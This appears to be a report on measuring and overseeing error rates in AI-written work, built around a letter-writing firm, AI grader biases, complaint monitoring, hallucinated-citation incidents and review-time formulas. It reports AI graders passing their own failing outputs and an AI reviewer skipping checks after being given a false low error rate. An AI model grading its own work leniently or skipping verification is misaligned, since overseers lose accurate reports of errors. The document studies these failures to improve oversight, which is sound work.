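The stated confidence was still useful for stratified sampling, because answers with higher confidence were usually more accurate. The researchers stratified GPT-5.5's answers to the text questions by confidence. The resulting estimate is right on average even if the confidence figures are badly wrong, because they are only used to assign answers to groups.

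In 5,000 simulated audits with 200 labels each, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points when each group received labels in proportion to its size. A simple random sample would have given an error of about 2.8 points, so proportional sampling needed roughly a fifth fewer labels for the same accuracy. Labeling the same number of answers from every group raised the error to 4.56 points, because a few groups held most of the answers and got too few labels.

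The letter firm would probably gain less. Suppose the AI is confident about 1,800 letters, of which 3% are wrong, and unsure about 200, of which 23% are wrong. A proportional sample of 200 would contain 180 letters from the first group and 20 from the second, and would save about 8% of the labels. If the firm already knew these error rates from earlier audits, it could check 157 from the first group and 43 from the second, and save 19%.

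### Biases in AI graders

A grader can also favor some outputs for reasons unrelated to their quality. When it compares two answers, it may pick one because it comes first or second. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and measured how far one position's share of wins was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19 points for Qwen 3 8B, a small model. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, had a gap of 8 points.

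An organization can check whether an AI grader favors answers because of their position by swapping their order and treating conflicting verdicts as a tie. Repeating the comparison in the same order doesn't reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same verdicts every time and still strongly favored one position. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) combined swapping with written criteria and step-by-step reasoning, which raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points.

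The evidence on whether graders favor longer answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's length and the verdict. Soumik gave graders pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long on average. Llama 3.3 70B chose the longer answer 44 percentage points more often than the shorter one, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B, so the choice of model can't explain why their results differ. Soumik's test is better evidence of bias because it keeps the content the same. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) also found that graders of answers about images were affected more by length than by position.

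Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's tests. When shown pairs of answers with the same content, four of the five AI graders strongly preferred the version with headings, bullet points and bold type to the one in plain prose. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while the four graders chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

Graders can also be too lenient with their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had models check whether answers met yes-or-no criteria that a computer could verify, such as containing no commas. When an answer failed a criterion, some graders were over 50% more likely to pass the answer if they had written it. In a programming test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures, but 97% of its verdicts were right, so such mistakes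 were rare. The bias was worse when graders compared two answers. A majority vote of several graders reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

The letter firm can avoid some of these problems by putting letters into one plain template and having the grader judge each letter separately. It also shouldn't rely on the AI that wrote a letter to approve it.

A small organization can rule out unsuitable graders before it pays experts to calibrate one. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, did this for an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They looked for missing or constant scores, compared five graders with one another and tested whether any favored related models. The checks showed that some of the coach's answers were cut off, and that one grader flagged invented facts that the other four did not. No dental expert had marked the answers, so the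 screening couldn't show which graders were accurate.

### Sorting letters for review

The grader from the main example is nearly useless for measuring the error rate but very good at choosing letters for an employee to read. It flags 78 letters, and 40 of them are wrong. Checking all 78 takes 13 hours. In 78 random letters, the employee would find only about four wrong ones.

The 1,922 letters the grader accepted contain 60 errors (3.1%), so the firm still needs the random audit. But if it has only 13 hours a month for catching errors, using the grader to choose which letters to check is a much better use of that time.

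### Comparing two versions

A grader can also help the firm decide whether a new model or prompt is better than the old one. If s and α are the same for both versions, the formula for q gives

difference in acceptance rates = (s − α) × difference in the share of correct letters

If a new prompt raises the error rate from 5% to 10%, the grader flags 5.8% of the letters instead of 3.9%, a rise only 38% as large as the real one. But the grader can check every letter. With 2,000 letters from each version, the 95% interval for the rise in the flag rate runs from 0.6 to 3.2 percentage points, so the firm can be fairly confident that the new prompt is worse. Two human audits of 100 letters each would be too small to establish that.

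A comparison of two versions can fail if the grader makes different mistakes on each. Crayton found this with the software that flags unsupported claims. Its overall score looked good, but in small samples its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3%, depending on which prompt had produced the answers. In a separate check of 300 matched cases, the software found that one prompt increased unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points, while the AI model used as the reference standard found an increase of only 2.3 points. In two other comparisons, the software and the reference model agreed on the direction of the change.

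Dorner and colleagues describe how a grader could even rank a worse model above a better one. If a grader marks answers by comparing them with its own, a better model loses points wherever it is right and the grader is wrong. At the letter firm, a grader that used last year's cancellation period would mark down a new model for using the current one. The firm should have a reviewer check some letters from both the old and new models, without knowing which model wrote each letter, before it relies on the grader's scores.

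### Checking narrow criteria

AI graders do best when the instructions leave little to interpret. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, 2026), 26 models and three trained examiners marked the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. The marking rules covered everything that mattered for ten of the answers, and all 29 graders gave those answers similar marks.

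The other five answers reached the right conclusion but left out a decisive legal citation, a case the grading rules didn't cover. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 gave marks in or near the 6-to-8 range. An organization that saw only the models' marks would have thought the question was settled, when somebody still needed to decide what the rule should be.

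*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) similarly found that graders came closest to human raters when a criterion described something visible in the text. They did worse when raters seemed to rely on outside knowledge, such as how well language learners usually write.

An AI grader may also be a better choice than untrained people. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two AI graders agreed with experts much more closely than paid online workers did on whether summaries were coherent, consistent and relevant. Neither the graders nor the workers agreed with the experts on fluency.

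The letter firm could therefore ask separate questions, such as whether the letter answers everything the customer asked and whether it promises anything that isn't in the contract. DeShong and colleagues recommend using ordinary software rather than an AI grader for any check that has a definite answer. For example, if the refund amount is in the billing system, a spreadsheet formula can compare it with the amount in the letter.

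## What do complaints, corrections and later outcomes reveal?

An organization gathers evidence of errors in its ordinary work, for example when a customer complains or an employee corrects a draft. Unlike audits, planted errors and AI graders, this evidence doesn't require anyone to set up a check, so collecting it takes little extra effort. Some of it comes from people who know things a reviewer doesn't, such as a customer who remembers what the firm promised on the phone. But it covers only the errors that somebody noticed and then reported or corrected.

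| Signal | What produces it | Errors it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Edits before sending | An employee changes the AI's draft | Errors the employee overlooks |
| Complaints | A customer objects to a letter | Errors the customer doesn't notice or doesn't mind |
| Refunds and corrections | The firm accepts that it made a mistake | Mistakes the firm disputes or never hears about |
| Appeals and reversals | Someone contests a decision and wins | Wrong decisions that people accept |
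| Reopened cases | The same problem comes back | Problems of customers who give up or leave |
| Reverted code | A programmer undoes an earlier change | Bugs that nobody finds, or that a new change repairs |

### From an error to a recorded complaint

Several things have to happen before a wrong letter becomes a useful record. The error has to affect someone, who has to notice it and report it. The firm then has to link the complaint to the AI's letter. Suppose all 100 wrong letters go out, each affects a customer, and the firm links every complaint correctly. Then

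recorded complaints = wrong letters × share of customers who notice × share of those who complain

If a firm's AI writes 100 wrong letters a month, 20% of the customers notice the error and 10% of those complain, the firm receives two complaints a month. If 80% notice and half of those complain, it receives 40 for the same number of wrong letters. Two complaints could also come from only five wrong letters, if customers notice and complain at the higher rates.

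Customers are more likely to report some kinds of error than others. A customer who is owed $95 and gets $80 has a good reason to complain, while one who is owed $80 and gets $95 may keep quiet. In the complaint log, the AI will then appear to make mistakes mostly at the customer's expense, even if it errs equally often in both directions. A letter that leaves out the customer's right to cancel may produce no complaints, because the customer doesn't know about the right.

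Coacci (2025) reports in *These 2 kinds of employees are emerging in the AI-generated ‘workslop’ era* that only about a third of people who receive poor AI-generated work from a coworker tell their teammates about it.

At the last step, the complaints team may also log a wrong refund under "billing", and then nobody will connect it with the AI. To prevent this, the firm can print a reference number on every letter and save the draft, the model name and the prompt version under that number.

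A random audit of sent letters can show roughly what share of errors lead to complaints. If a firm sends 2,000 letters a month and an audit of 400 finds 20 with errors, it sends between about 66 and 152 wrong letters a month (95% confidence interval). If it receives ten complaints a month about errors, between about 7% and 15% of wrong letters lead to a complaint.

### Control charts

If customers notice and complain about a roughly constant share of the AI's errors, the number of complaints rises and falls with the number of errors. A firm that has received about ten complaints a month for a year therefore has reason to suspect more errors in a month with 25. But the number of complaints alone doesn't show whether the AI gets 1% or 10% of the letters wrong.

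Factories have used control charts since the 1920s to separate such changes from ordinary variation. Suppose the firm's monthly complaints over the past year were 9, 14, 7, 12, 10, 5, 13, 8, 15, 11, 6 and 10, an average of 10. When events are rare and unrelated, the standard deviation of their monthly count is about the square root of the average. A control chart usually has its limits three standard deviations from the average:

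limits = 10 ± 3 × √10 = 10 ± 9.5

The firm plots the number of complaints each month and investigates any month with 20 or more complaints, or none. The 15 complaints in one month and the 5 in another need no special explanation. If nothing has changed, chance will produce 20 or more complaints about once in 290 months.

The chart works much better when complaints are common. Suppose a new model doubles the number of wrong letters, and so doubles the average number of complaints:

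| Usual complaints a month | The firm investigates at | Chance of reaching this in a month after errors double |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 or more | 11% |
| 10 | 20 or more | 53% |
| 40 | 59 or more | 99% |

With two complaints a month, the firm would take nine months on average to notice that its AI's error rate had doubled. The chart is also poor at detecting small changes. If the error rate rises from 5% to 6%, average monthly complaints rise from 10 to 12, and the chance of reaching 20 in a given month is only about 2%.

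The firm has to recalculate the limits when the number of letters changes. If it sends 3,000 letters in a month instead of 2,000, it should expect 15 complaints, with limits of about 3 and 27.

A number outside the limits can have causes other than the AI. Customers may be complaining more because the firm has raised its prices or put a complaint button on its website. The firm can check whether complaints about matters unrelated to the letters have risen too. Quality can also change while the chart stays within its limits. Complaints could stay level if a new model made fewer mistakes with amounts, which customers notice, but left out more of the customers' rights without their noticing.

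### Late complaints

Delays in complaints make a sudden change look gradual. Suppose 20% of complaints arrive in the same month as the letter, 50% the next month and 30% the month after. On May 1 the firm switches to a model that makes twice as many errors. It can expect 12 complaints in May, because most still concern letters from March and April, then 17 in June and 20 in July. The chance of an alarm is 2% in May, 26% in June and 53% in July, by which time the firm has sent thousands of letters with the new model.

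Sorting complaints by the date of the letter makes the change clearer. Under the old model, a month's letters led to an average of seven complaints by the end of the following month. The May letters will lead to about 14 by the end of June. The firm should compare May's letters with earlier ones after the same amount of time, because recent letters look better when some of their complaints haven't arrived yet.

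### Silence and missing outcomes

Managers often assume that work was good if nobody complained about it. If the letter firm receives ten complaints about 2,000 letters, someone will probably report that 99.5% of the letters were fine.

Appeals are similarly hard to interpret. Suppose the firm refuses a refund in 200 of the month's letters, 20 customers appeal, and 12 of them win. The firm knows that 12 refusals were wrong and 8 were right, but nothing about the other 180, so anywhere from 12 to 192 refusals could be wrong. If it reports an error rate of 6% (12 of 200), it assumes that all 180 unappealed refusals were right. If it reports 60% (12 of 20), it assumes that they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, although customers with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal.

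The firm can narrow this range by drawing 60 of the 180 silent cases at random and having an employee decide each one again without seeing the AI's letter. If six of these 60 refusals were wrong, it can estimate 18 among the 180 and 30 among all 200, or 15%. The 95% interval is roughly 10% to 24%.

This works because the evidence for a refund is in the customer's file. A lender can't tell from the file whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. To find out, it could approve a small random share of the applications the AI would refuse and see who repays. It would lose money on some of these loans, so it might limit the test to small loans and applicants just below the cutoff.

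Suppose an AI system warns a hospital that a patient is getting worse, a doctor treats the patient, and the patient recovers. In the records, a correct warning that led to good treatment looks the same as a false alarm. Leaving other patients untreated to see which warnings were right would be unethical. The hospital could instead have doctors review a sample of warnings using only the information available at the time, though the doctors will sometimes disagree.

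### When employees stop editing

Edits give the firm much faster feedback than complaints. If employees normally send 60% of the 2,000 monthly letters exactly as the AI wrote them, random variation should only move that share between about 57% and 63%. A rise to 70% would be a clear change, but the firm couldn't tell from the edits alone whether the drafts had improved or employees had stopped reading them carefully.

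The UC Davis hospital has the same problem with its AI-drafted notes. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the shares of notes that are heavily edited and not edited at all, because a change in either could be an early sign that doctors are reviewing differently. The hospital is also studying whether the edit figures measure quality by checking how closely they match the doctors' ratings.

The letter firm can combine the edit data with its other checks. If a random audit still finds errors in 5% of drafts, and reviewers now catch 40% of planted errors instead of 60%, the missing edits are a sign of careless reading. If the drafts' error rate has fallen to 3% and the catch rate hasn't changed, the drafts have probably improved.

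Employees also need an easy way to record why they changed the AI's output. A menu with "wrong fact", "missing information" and "style" takes a few seconds to use, and without it a corrected refund amount counts the same as a changed greeting.

### A company that doubled its code output

When programmers revert, or undo, a change to shared code, their software records it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used such records from a mid-sized software company. It analysed 196,212 pull requests, or proposed code changes, by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year.

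The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. This looks like twice the output with no loss of quality, but the number of reverts did go up. The researchers estimated how much each type of change had grown per developer after adopting AI, at the level of AI use in April 2026:

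| Type of change | Growth per developer |
|---|---|
| All pull requests | 1.8 times |
| New features | 2.1 times |
| Bug fixes | 2.6 times |
| Reverts | 1.4 times |

By these estimates, each developer produced about 40% more reverts, but total output grew by 80%, so the share of changes that were reverted fell by about a fifth. A manager who cares about the quality of the average change would look at the share, while one who has to deal with outages from bad changes would care more about the number of reverts.

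Bug fixes increased, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra ones repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. In the week after an AI-written change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than after other changes. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so most of the difference in bug fixes seems to come from the author being busier in general.

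Over the same period, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. If the weaker human review had let through a lot of faulty code, reverts and follow-up fixes should have risen. He and colleagues therefore treat the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

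These results don't rule out a slower or less visible decline. Programmers can revert only the faults they know about, and they often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Code can also work correctly today but be so hard to understand that every later change takes longer. The researchers had no data on outages or on what customers experienced. Similarly, if the letter firm counted the letters it withdraws, it would miss every wrong letter that nobody questions.

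Other data also show more output and more bugs. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a study of over 10,000 developers by Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and their bug counts were 9% higher. If both figures are totals for similar teams, the heavy AI users counted about 45% fewer bugs per pull request. Their code may have been better, or they may have split up their work differently or not yet found many of the bugs.

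### Rework by colleagues

When an employee passes on a poor AI draft, a colleague often has to repair it. Researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University call such material "workslop", meaning mostly AI-generated content that appears to complete a task but lacks the substance to be useful. *Workslop*, their survey of 962 US desk workers, found that 38% had received some from colleagues and spent an average of about 3.4 hours a month dealing with it. Of all respondents, 52.7% said they had sent some. *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) reports similar figures from 1,150 employees, of whom 41% recalled receiving workslop and 53% admitted sending it.

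Employees would have spent some of these hours even without AI, because they had to repair colleagues' bad work before AI too. According to AB magazine, a single piece of workslop takes up almost two hours of an employee's time, but the same work done without AI would have taken up only about 20 minutes less. BetterUp and Stanford put the cost at $186 per employee a month. If this covers the full two hours, the additional cost of AI is closer to $31. Both times are employees' own estimates, and few people can say accurately how long they would have spent on a version written without AI.

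Workday's *Beyond Productivity*, from January 2026, estimates that rework cancels out about 37% of the time employees save with AI. Workday sells business software that includes AI, so it has some interest in the result, though this figure is unfavorable to AI.

In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft employees described good and bad ways for colleagues to use AI. Of these employees, 187 (18.9%) wrote about senders who save time by leaving the checking or editing to the recipient. The share who have experienced this could be much higher, because the question didn't ask about it directly.

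An organization can easily overlook rework because the people who save time are often not the ones who lose it. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of office workflows, shows that average time savings per task can overstate the gain to the organization when errors create work elsewhere. At the letter firm, the employees who send the letters may look faster every month while the complaints team works overtime. The complaints team could record the hours it spends on each wrong letter, along with the letter's reference number, so that managers can compare the time lost with the time saved.

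### A report for the Australian government

A few public failures of checking are documented well enough to show what happened. In December 2024, the Australian government hired the consulting firm Deloitte to examine the system behind its compliance rules for people on welfare. Deloitte's final report was dated July 4, 2025. On August 22, a journalist told the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations that a welfare academic had found many errors in it.

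The report attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It also got the title of a real article wrong and cited the article for a point that the article didn't make. Five days later, the journalist reported more errors to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. Fortune (2025) identifies the academic as Chris Rudge of Sydney University and adds that the report contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

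Deloitte had used AI to complete and format citations and to summarize a court case, and accepted that this had probably contributed to the errors. The department had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code, but said Deloitte never told it that AI had caused the mistakes. The department demanded that Deloitte return the final payment of A$97,587. Deloitte sent a corrected report on September 26 and stood by its findings and recommendations.

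In its apology of October 14, Deloitte (2025) said "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The firm therefore had a formal review process, and the department also published the report without noticing the problem. Formatting footnotes looks like a low-risk use of AI, so a reviewer who concentrated on the recommendations could easily have skipped the footnotes. Rudge knew the field well enough to doubt the sources, but once someone had doubts, checking whether a book existed took only a message to its supposed author.

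### Invented citations in court

In April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologized to a New York bankruptcy judge for an emergency motion that contained AI hallucinations (Bloomberg Law, *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination*, 2026). The firm filed the motion on April 9 and dated its apology April 18, so the errors came to light within nine days. Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports that opposing lawyers found them.

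Sullivan & Cromwell had rules and mandatory training on AI but still submitted a court filing with AI errors. The firm admitted that its standard review had also failed to catch them, according to Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*. It then rechecked all its other filings in the case. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* says the firm found some minor clerical errors but nothing else it attributed to AI.

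*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute over legal fees in which a corrected brief still had errors. In January, the defendants told the court that the other side's brief contained invented quotations. The next day, the lawyer responsible admitted using AI to revise the brief without checking the citations, and filed a new version. The quotation marks were gone, but the new version still described the cases inaccurately, and the defendants had to write to the court again.

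According to Brinsa, the lawyer chaired the firm's AI committee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court fined the lawyer $2,500 but did not penalize the firm. The letter firm should likewise have someone check a corrected letter against the customer's file, especially if the AI also wrote the correction.

In another Delaware case, the court itself found false citations in a 2025 brief. In November 2026, the judge fined two lawyers $3,000 but spared a local colleague who had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility for it (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). The local lawyer was nominally a second reviewer but had little time to check the brief.

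Courts are unusually good at exposing such errors because opposing lawyers are paid to look for weaknesses in a brief, and judges and their staff read it too. Finding the errors can still be expensive. In October 2026, a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered false AI citations (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). A customer who receives a letter with a mistake about a $15 refund has much less reason to investigate.

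### Why public cases can't give an error rate

Calculating an error rate requires knowing how many documents people wrote with AI and how many of those were wrong. Public cases provide neither number. For example, Liu and colleagues found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. If those were all the bad filings among a million written with AI, the error rate would be about 0.1%. If they were a tenth of the bad filings among 100,000, it would be about 10%.

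The cases that become public also differ from ordinary mistakes. It is easier to prove that a cited book doesn't exist than that a recommendation is bad. Journalists are more interested in famous firms than in unknown ones. A private company that finds AI errors in a consultant's report can ask for a refund without making the errors public. The number of known cases may rise even if the share of bad documents is falling, because more people use AI or because opponents have learned to look for fake citations.

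An organization can still use public cases to decide what to look for in its own files. After reading about Deloitte, a consulting firm could take 100 random citations from its recent reports and try to open each source. This would take a day or two and give the firm its own citation error rate. Similarly, if one customer of the letter firm reports an outdated cancellation period, an employee should search for that period in every letter sent since the contract changed, because most other customers who received it probably haven't complained.

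## How much checking is worth its cost?

Audits and complaints can show a firm how many errors get through, but not how much time it should spend preventing them. Checking all 2,000 letters against the customers' files takes 333 hours a month. That is too long if a wrong letter only requires a two-minute apology, and probably not long enough if it leads to a lawsuit.

### The best checking time

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a formula for the best checking time. It uses four quantities:

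- q is the share of drafts that contain an error.
- κ is the average time, in minutes, a reviewer needs to find an error that is there.
- R is the time it takes to repair an error the reviewer finds.
- c is the time an escaped error costs everyone who has to deal with it later.

If a letter contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). With κ = 5, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in five minutes and 86% in ten.

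At the start of a check, each minute has a chance of about q/κ of turning up an error, and finding one saves c − R minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if q(c − R)/κ is more than 1, which means the error rate has to be above a threshold:

q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

The longer the reviewer looks without finding anything, the less likely it is that another minute will help. The reviewer should stop when another minute of checking saves only one minute on average:

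q(c − R)/κ × e^(−V/κ) = 1

Solving for V gives the best checking time:

V = κ ln(q/q†)

Suppose κ is 5 minutes at the letter firm, R is 10 minutes, and c is 600 minutes, or ten hours of phone calls and corrections. The threshold is then 5 ÷ 590, or 0.85%. The firm's 5% error rate is 5.9 times that, so the best checking time is 5 × ln(5.9), or about 8.9 minutes a letter. Checking for that long cuts escaped errors from 100 to about 17 a month.

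| Time per letter | Checking | Repairs | Escaped errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 hours | 0 hours | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| 8.9 minutes | 296 hours | 14 hours | 169 hours | 479 hours |
| 20 minutes | 667 hours | 16 hours | 18 hours | 701 hours |

If an escaped error takes up only 60 minutes, the threshold rises to 10%, and checking every letter isn't worthwhile. Even a one-minute check would take 33 hours a month and save only 15.

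The firm can do better by spending more time checking the letters that are more likely to contain errors. With c at 600 minutes, it should spend 4.3 minutes on each of the 1,600 routine letters, which have an error rate of 2%, and 15 minutes on each of the 400 disputes, which have a rate of 17%. About 17 errors still go undetected, but checking takes 214 hours instead of 296. With c at 60 minutes, only the disputes are worth checking, for about 2.7 minutes each.

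### Better AI and misplaced trust

A more accurate AI reduces checking time, but it doesn't reduce the number of errors that reach customers until its error rate falls below the 0.85% threshold, where the firm stops checking altogether. If the rate falls from 5% to 1%, the best checking time drops from 8.9 minutes to 0.8, which saves the firm 268 hours a month. But about 17 wrong letters still reach customers, because the reviewers now catch only 3 of the 20 errors.

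Making errors easier to find does improve the letters. If links to the customer's records halve κ to 2.5 minutes, the best checking time falls to 6.2 minutes and escaped errors fall to about eight.

Too much trust in the AI looks like a productivity gain. Suppose the error rate is 5%, but the reviewers think it is 2.5% and spend 5.4 minutes on each letter. The firm seems to save 118 hours a month. However, 34 wrong letters escape instead of 17, which costs another 169 hours, so it actually loses 51. If the reviewers believe the error rate is m times lower than it really is, but still check for some time, the loss per letter is

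κ(m − 1 − ln m)

The same formula gives the loss from trusting the AI too little. Reviewers who think the error rate is 10% waste about 32 hours a month, less than those who think it is 2.5%. The pattern holds when the estimate is further off: a firm that believes its error rate is 0.5% won't check at all and loses 521 hours, while one that believes it is 50% checks too long and loses 234. When the error rate is uncertain, it is safer to assume that the AI is worse than it seems.

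### How realistic are the assumptions?

A firm can estimate q with a random audit and κ with planted errors. If reviewers spend five minutes on each letter and catch 60% of the planted errors, κ is −5 ÷ ln(0.4), or about 5.5 minutes.

The cost of an escaped error is much harder to estimate. Customers or another department may bear a large part of it, and rare disasters can make up most of the average. If one escaped error in a hundred leads to a legal dispute that takes 500 hours, that alone adds 300 minutes to c.

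The formula also assumes that a reviewer will eventually find any error. But if 20 of the 100 wrong letters quote a cancellation period that nobody at the firm knows is outdated, reviewers will miss those 20 however long they look. The best checking time then falls to 7.8 minutes, and they miss 37 errors instead of 17.

κ may also change when the AI improves. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, and the ones that remain may be harder to spot. If the error rate falls to 1% but κ doubles to 10 minutes, the threshold rises to 1.7%. The firm should then stop checking. It will send out 20 wrong letters each month, slightly more than with the old AI, but still save a lot of time overall.

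Lijo also assumes that each draft has at most one important error, repairs always work, there are no false alarms, and reviewers read to the end even after finding an error. If reviewers stop at the first error, slightly more errors get through when the AI is better. When Lijo changed how the chance of finding an error grows with time, the logarithmic formula no longer held. But over-trust still made the work faster and worse in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the work was no better in the other. That conclusion is therefore more reliable than the exact number of minutes.

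### An AI reviewer with a false error rate

Lijo tested part of the theory on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked short briefs, each with nine financial figures from three companies, and could look up every figure in the companies' filings. Some briefs contained one planted error. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs had an error.

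In one test, 30% of the briefs were wrong. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer caught every error. When Lijo said the rate was 3%, the reviewer didn't look anything up in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. This saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to the errors the reviewer missed.

Telling the reviewer to treat the 3% figure as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 briefs, the reviewer called the figure unverified but checked nothing.

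The experiment provides no direct evidence about people. It isn't strong evidence that AI reviewers are careless either, because 3% is below 4.5%, so skipping a full check was the right choice by the arithmetic in the instructions. Firms that set up AI reviewers shouldn't put a vendor's accuracy figure in the instructions unless they have measured it on their own work.

### How much time does AI save after review?

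When OpenAI announced its GDPval study, it said that leading models could do the tasks about 100 times faster than experts, but that figure counts only the time the AI takes. Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated how much time experts would save if they had to review the AI's work and redo it when it wasn't good enough.

The tasks took experts an average of 404 minutes by hand, and reviewing an AI version took 109. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes and beat the human version 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61% from scratch, the average time is

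4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) = 360 minutes

A single try with GPT-5 makes the expert 1.12 times as fast as without AI. Asking GPT-5 to try again until the result is good enough raises this to 1.39 times. With the older GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of comparisons, a single try would have made the work slower.

The 1.12 figure is probably too pessimistic, because work can be usable without being better than an expert's. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing work, only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If only that share needed redoing, the expert would be about 2.2 times as fast. But this calculation assumes that reviewers notice every bad result, and it leaves out the damage from catastrophic mistakes.

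Newer models probably need fewer repairs than GPT-5, which is from 2025, though OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article on the news site EconoTimes. Even a perfect, instant AI can make the expert at most 3.7 times as fast if review still takes 109 minutes.

Time savings are also hard to judge without knowing how many extra errors come with them. Lijo suggests dividing the minutes saved per task by the increase in the error rate. In a study of consultants, those who used GPT-4 after a short introduction to prompting finished a difficult task in 26.2 minutes, compared with 37.7 for those without AI, but they were wrong 40% of the time, compared with 15.5%. Dividing the 11.5 minutes saved by the 0.245 increase in the error rate gives about 47 minutes, so GPT-4 was worth using on this task only if a wrong answer took less time than that to correct.

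Newer evidence comes mostly from software. Lijo cites two studies by the AI evaluator METR. In the first, experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025. In a follow-up late that year, returning programmers took about 18% less time with AI, but there were only nine, and METR warned that they might not be typical.

At the company that doubled its code output, He and colleagues found that each reviewer had to handle about twice as many changes as before, so the company may have saved some of its time by checking less.

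*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company. Those who used AI for reviews found it no easier to keep up with the number of changes to review. AI review may still help, since overloaded teams may be the most likely to try it. The programmers found it more useful to get more support for reviewing, move some checks earlier, and concentrate on the most important concerns.

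### Choosing a level of review

Many organizations decide how much to check based only on the stakes, as Hom does. Under the formula, how often the AI is wrong and how quickly someone can find an error also matter. Reversibility matters because c is low for a mistake the firm can easily undo.

| An escaped error is | Example | Before sending | Random audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and hard to undo | A letter that admits legal liability | Full review of every letter | Yes, to measure what reviewers miss |
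| Costly but correctable | A wrong refund amount | Full review if the error rate is above the threshold | Yes |
| Cheap and easy to correct | A wrong time for a routine callback | Usually no review | Yes, a small one |
| Obvious and harmless | A weak idea in a private brainstorming list | No review | No |

A firm that wants to stop checking needs evidence that its error rate is below the threshold, q†. By the rule of three, it must find no errors in about 3/q† randomly chosen letters. That is 352 letters if an escaped error loses the firm ten hours, and about 3,600 if the loss is a hundred hours. The larger sample is nearly two months of the firm's output, so the firm should fully review the most serious letters even if the AI seems excellent.

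Many good AIs would fail this test. One with a true error rate of 0.5%, well below the 0.85% threshold, has only a 17% chance of producing 352 correct letters in a row. If an error turns up, the firm can audit more letters and see whether the upper confidence limit falls below the threshold.

The firm can also lower the cost of errors instead of checking more. For example, if it holds refund payments for two days after sending the letters, customers and employees have time to report a wrong amount before the money goes out.

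*Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper on AI-made study materials at a university, recommends having a named tutor check the materials before release rather than leaving the checking to students. One check then serves the whole class. The paper also recommends counting this work in the tutor's paid hours and logging the time spent and changes made on each item, so that a decline in checking is visible.

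Small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria also found that AI saved time only if they could make its drafts safe to send to clients (*Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, 2026). At one law practice, a librarian checked the legislation in AI drafts against the official gazette. Leaving the checking to the recipient is less efficient and can cause resentment. One of the Microsoft employees surveyed by Choudhuri and colleagues hated receiving AI text with a note asking the reader to verify it.

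### Norwegian newsrooms that check every story

VG, Norway's largest newspaper, uses AI to suggest headlines, search terms and other details for about 200 new articles a day. A second AI model checks the suggestions first. In October 2026, it rejected about one in six across all the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist then checks the rest, and in some newsrooms an editor does too (Trattner, 2026, *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*). VG also says on OpenAI Academy that a journalist checks everything before publication.

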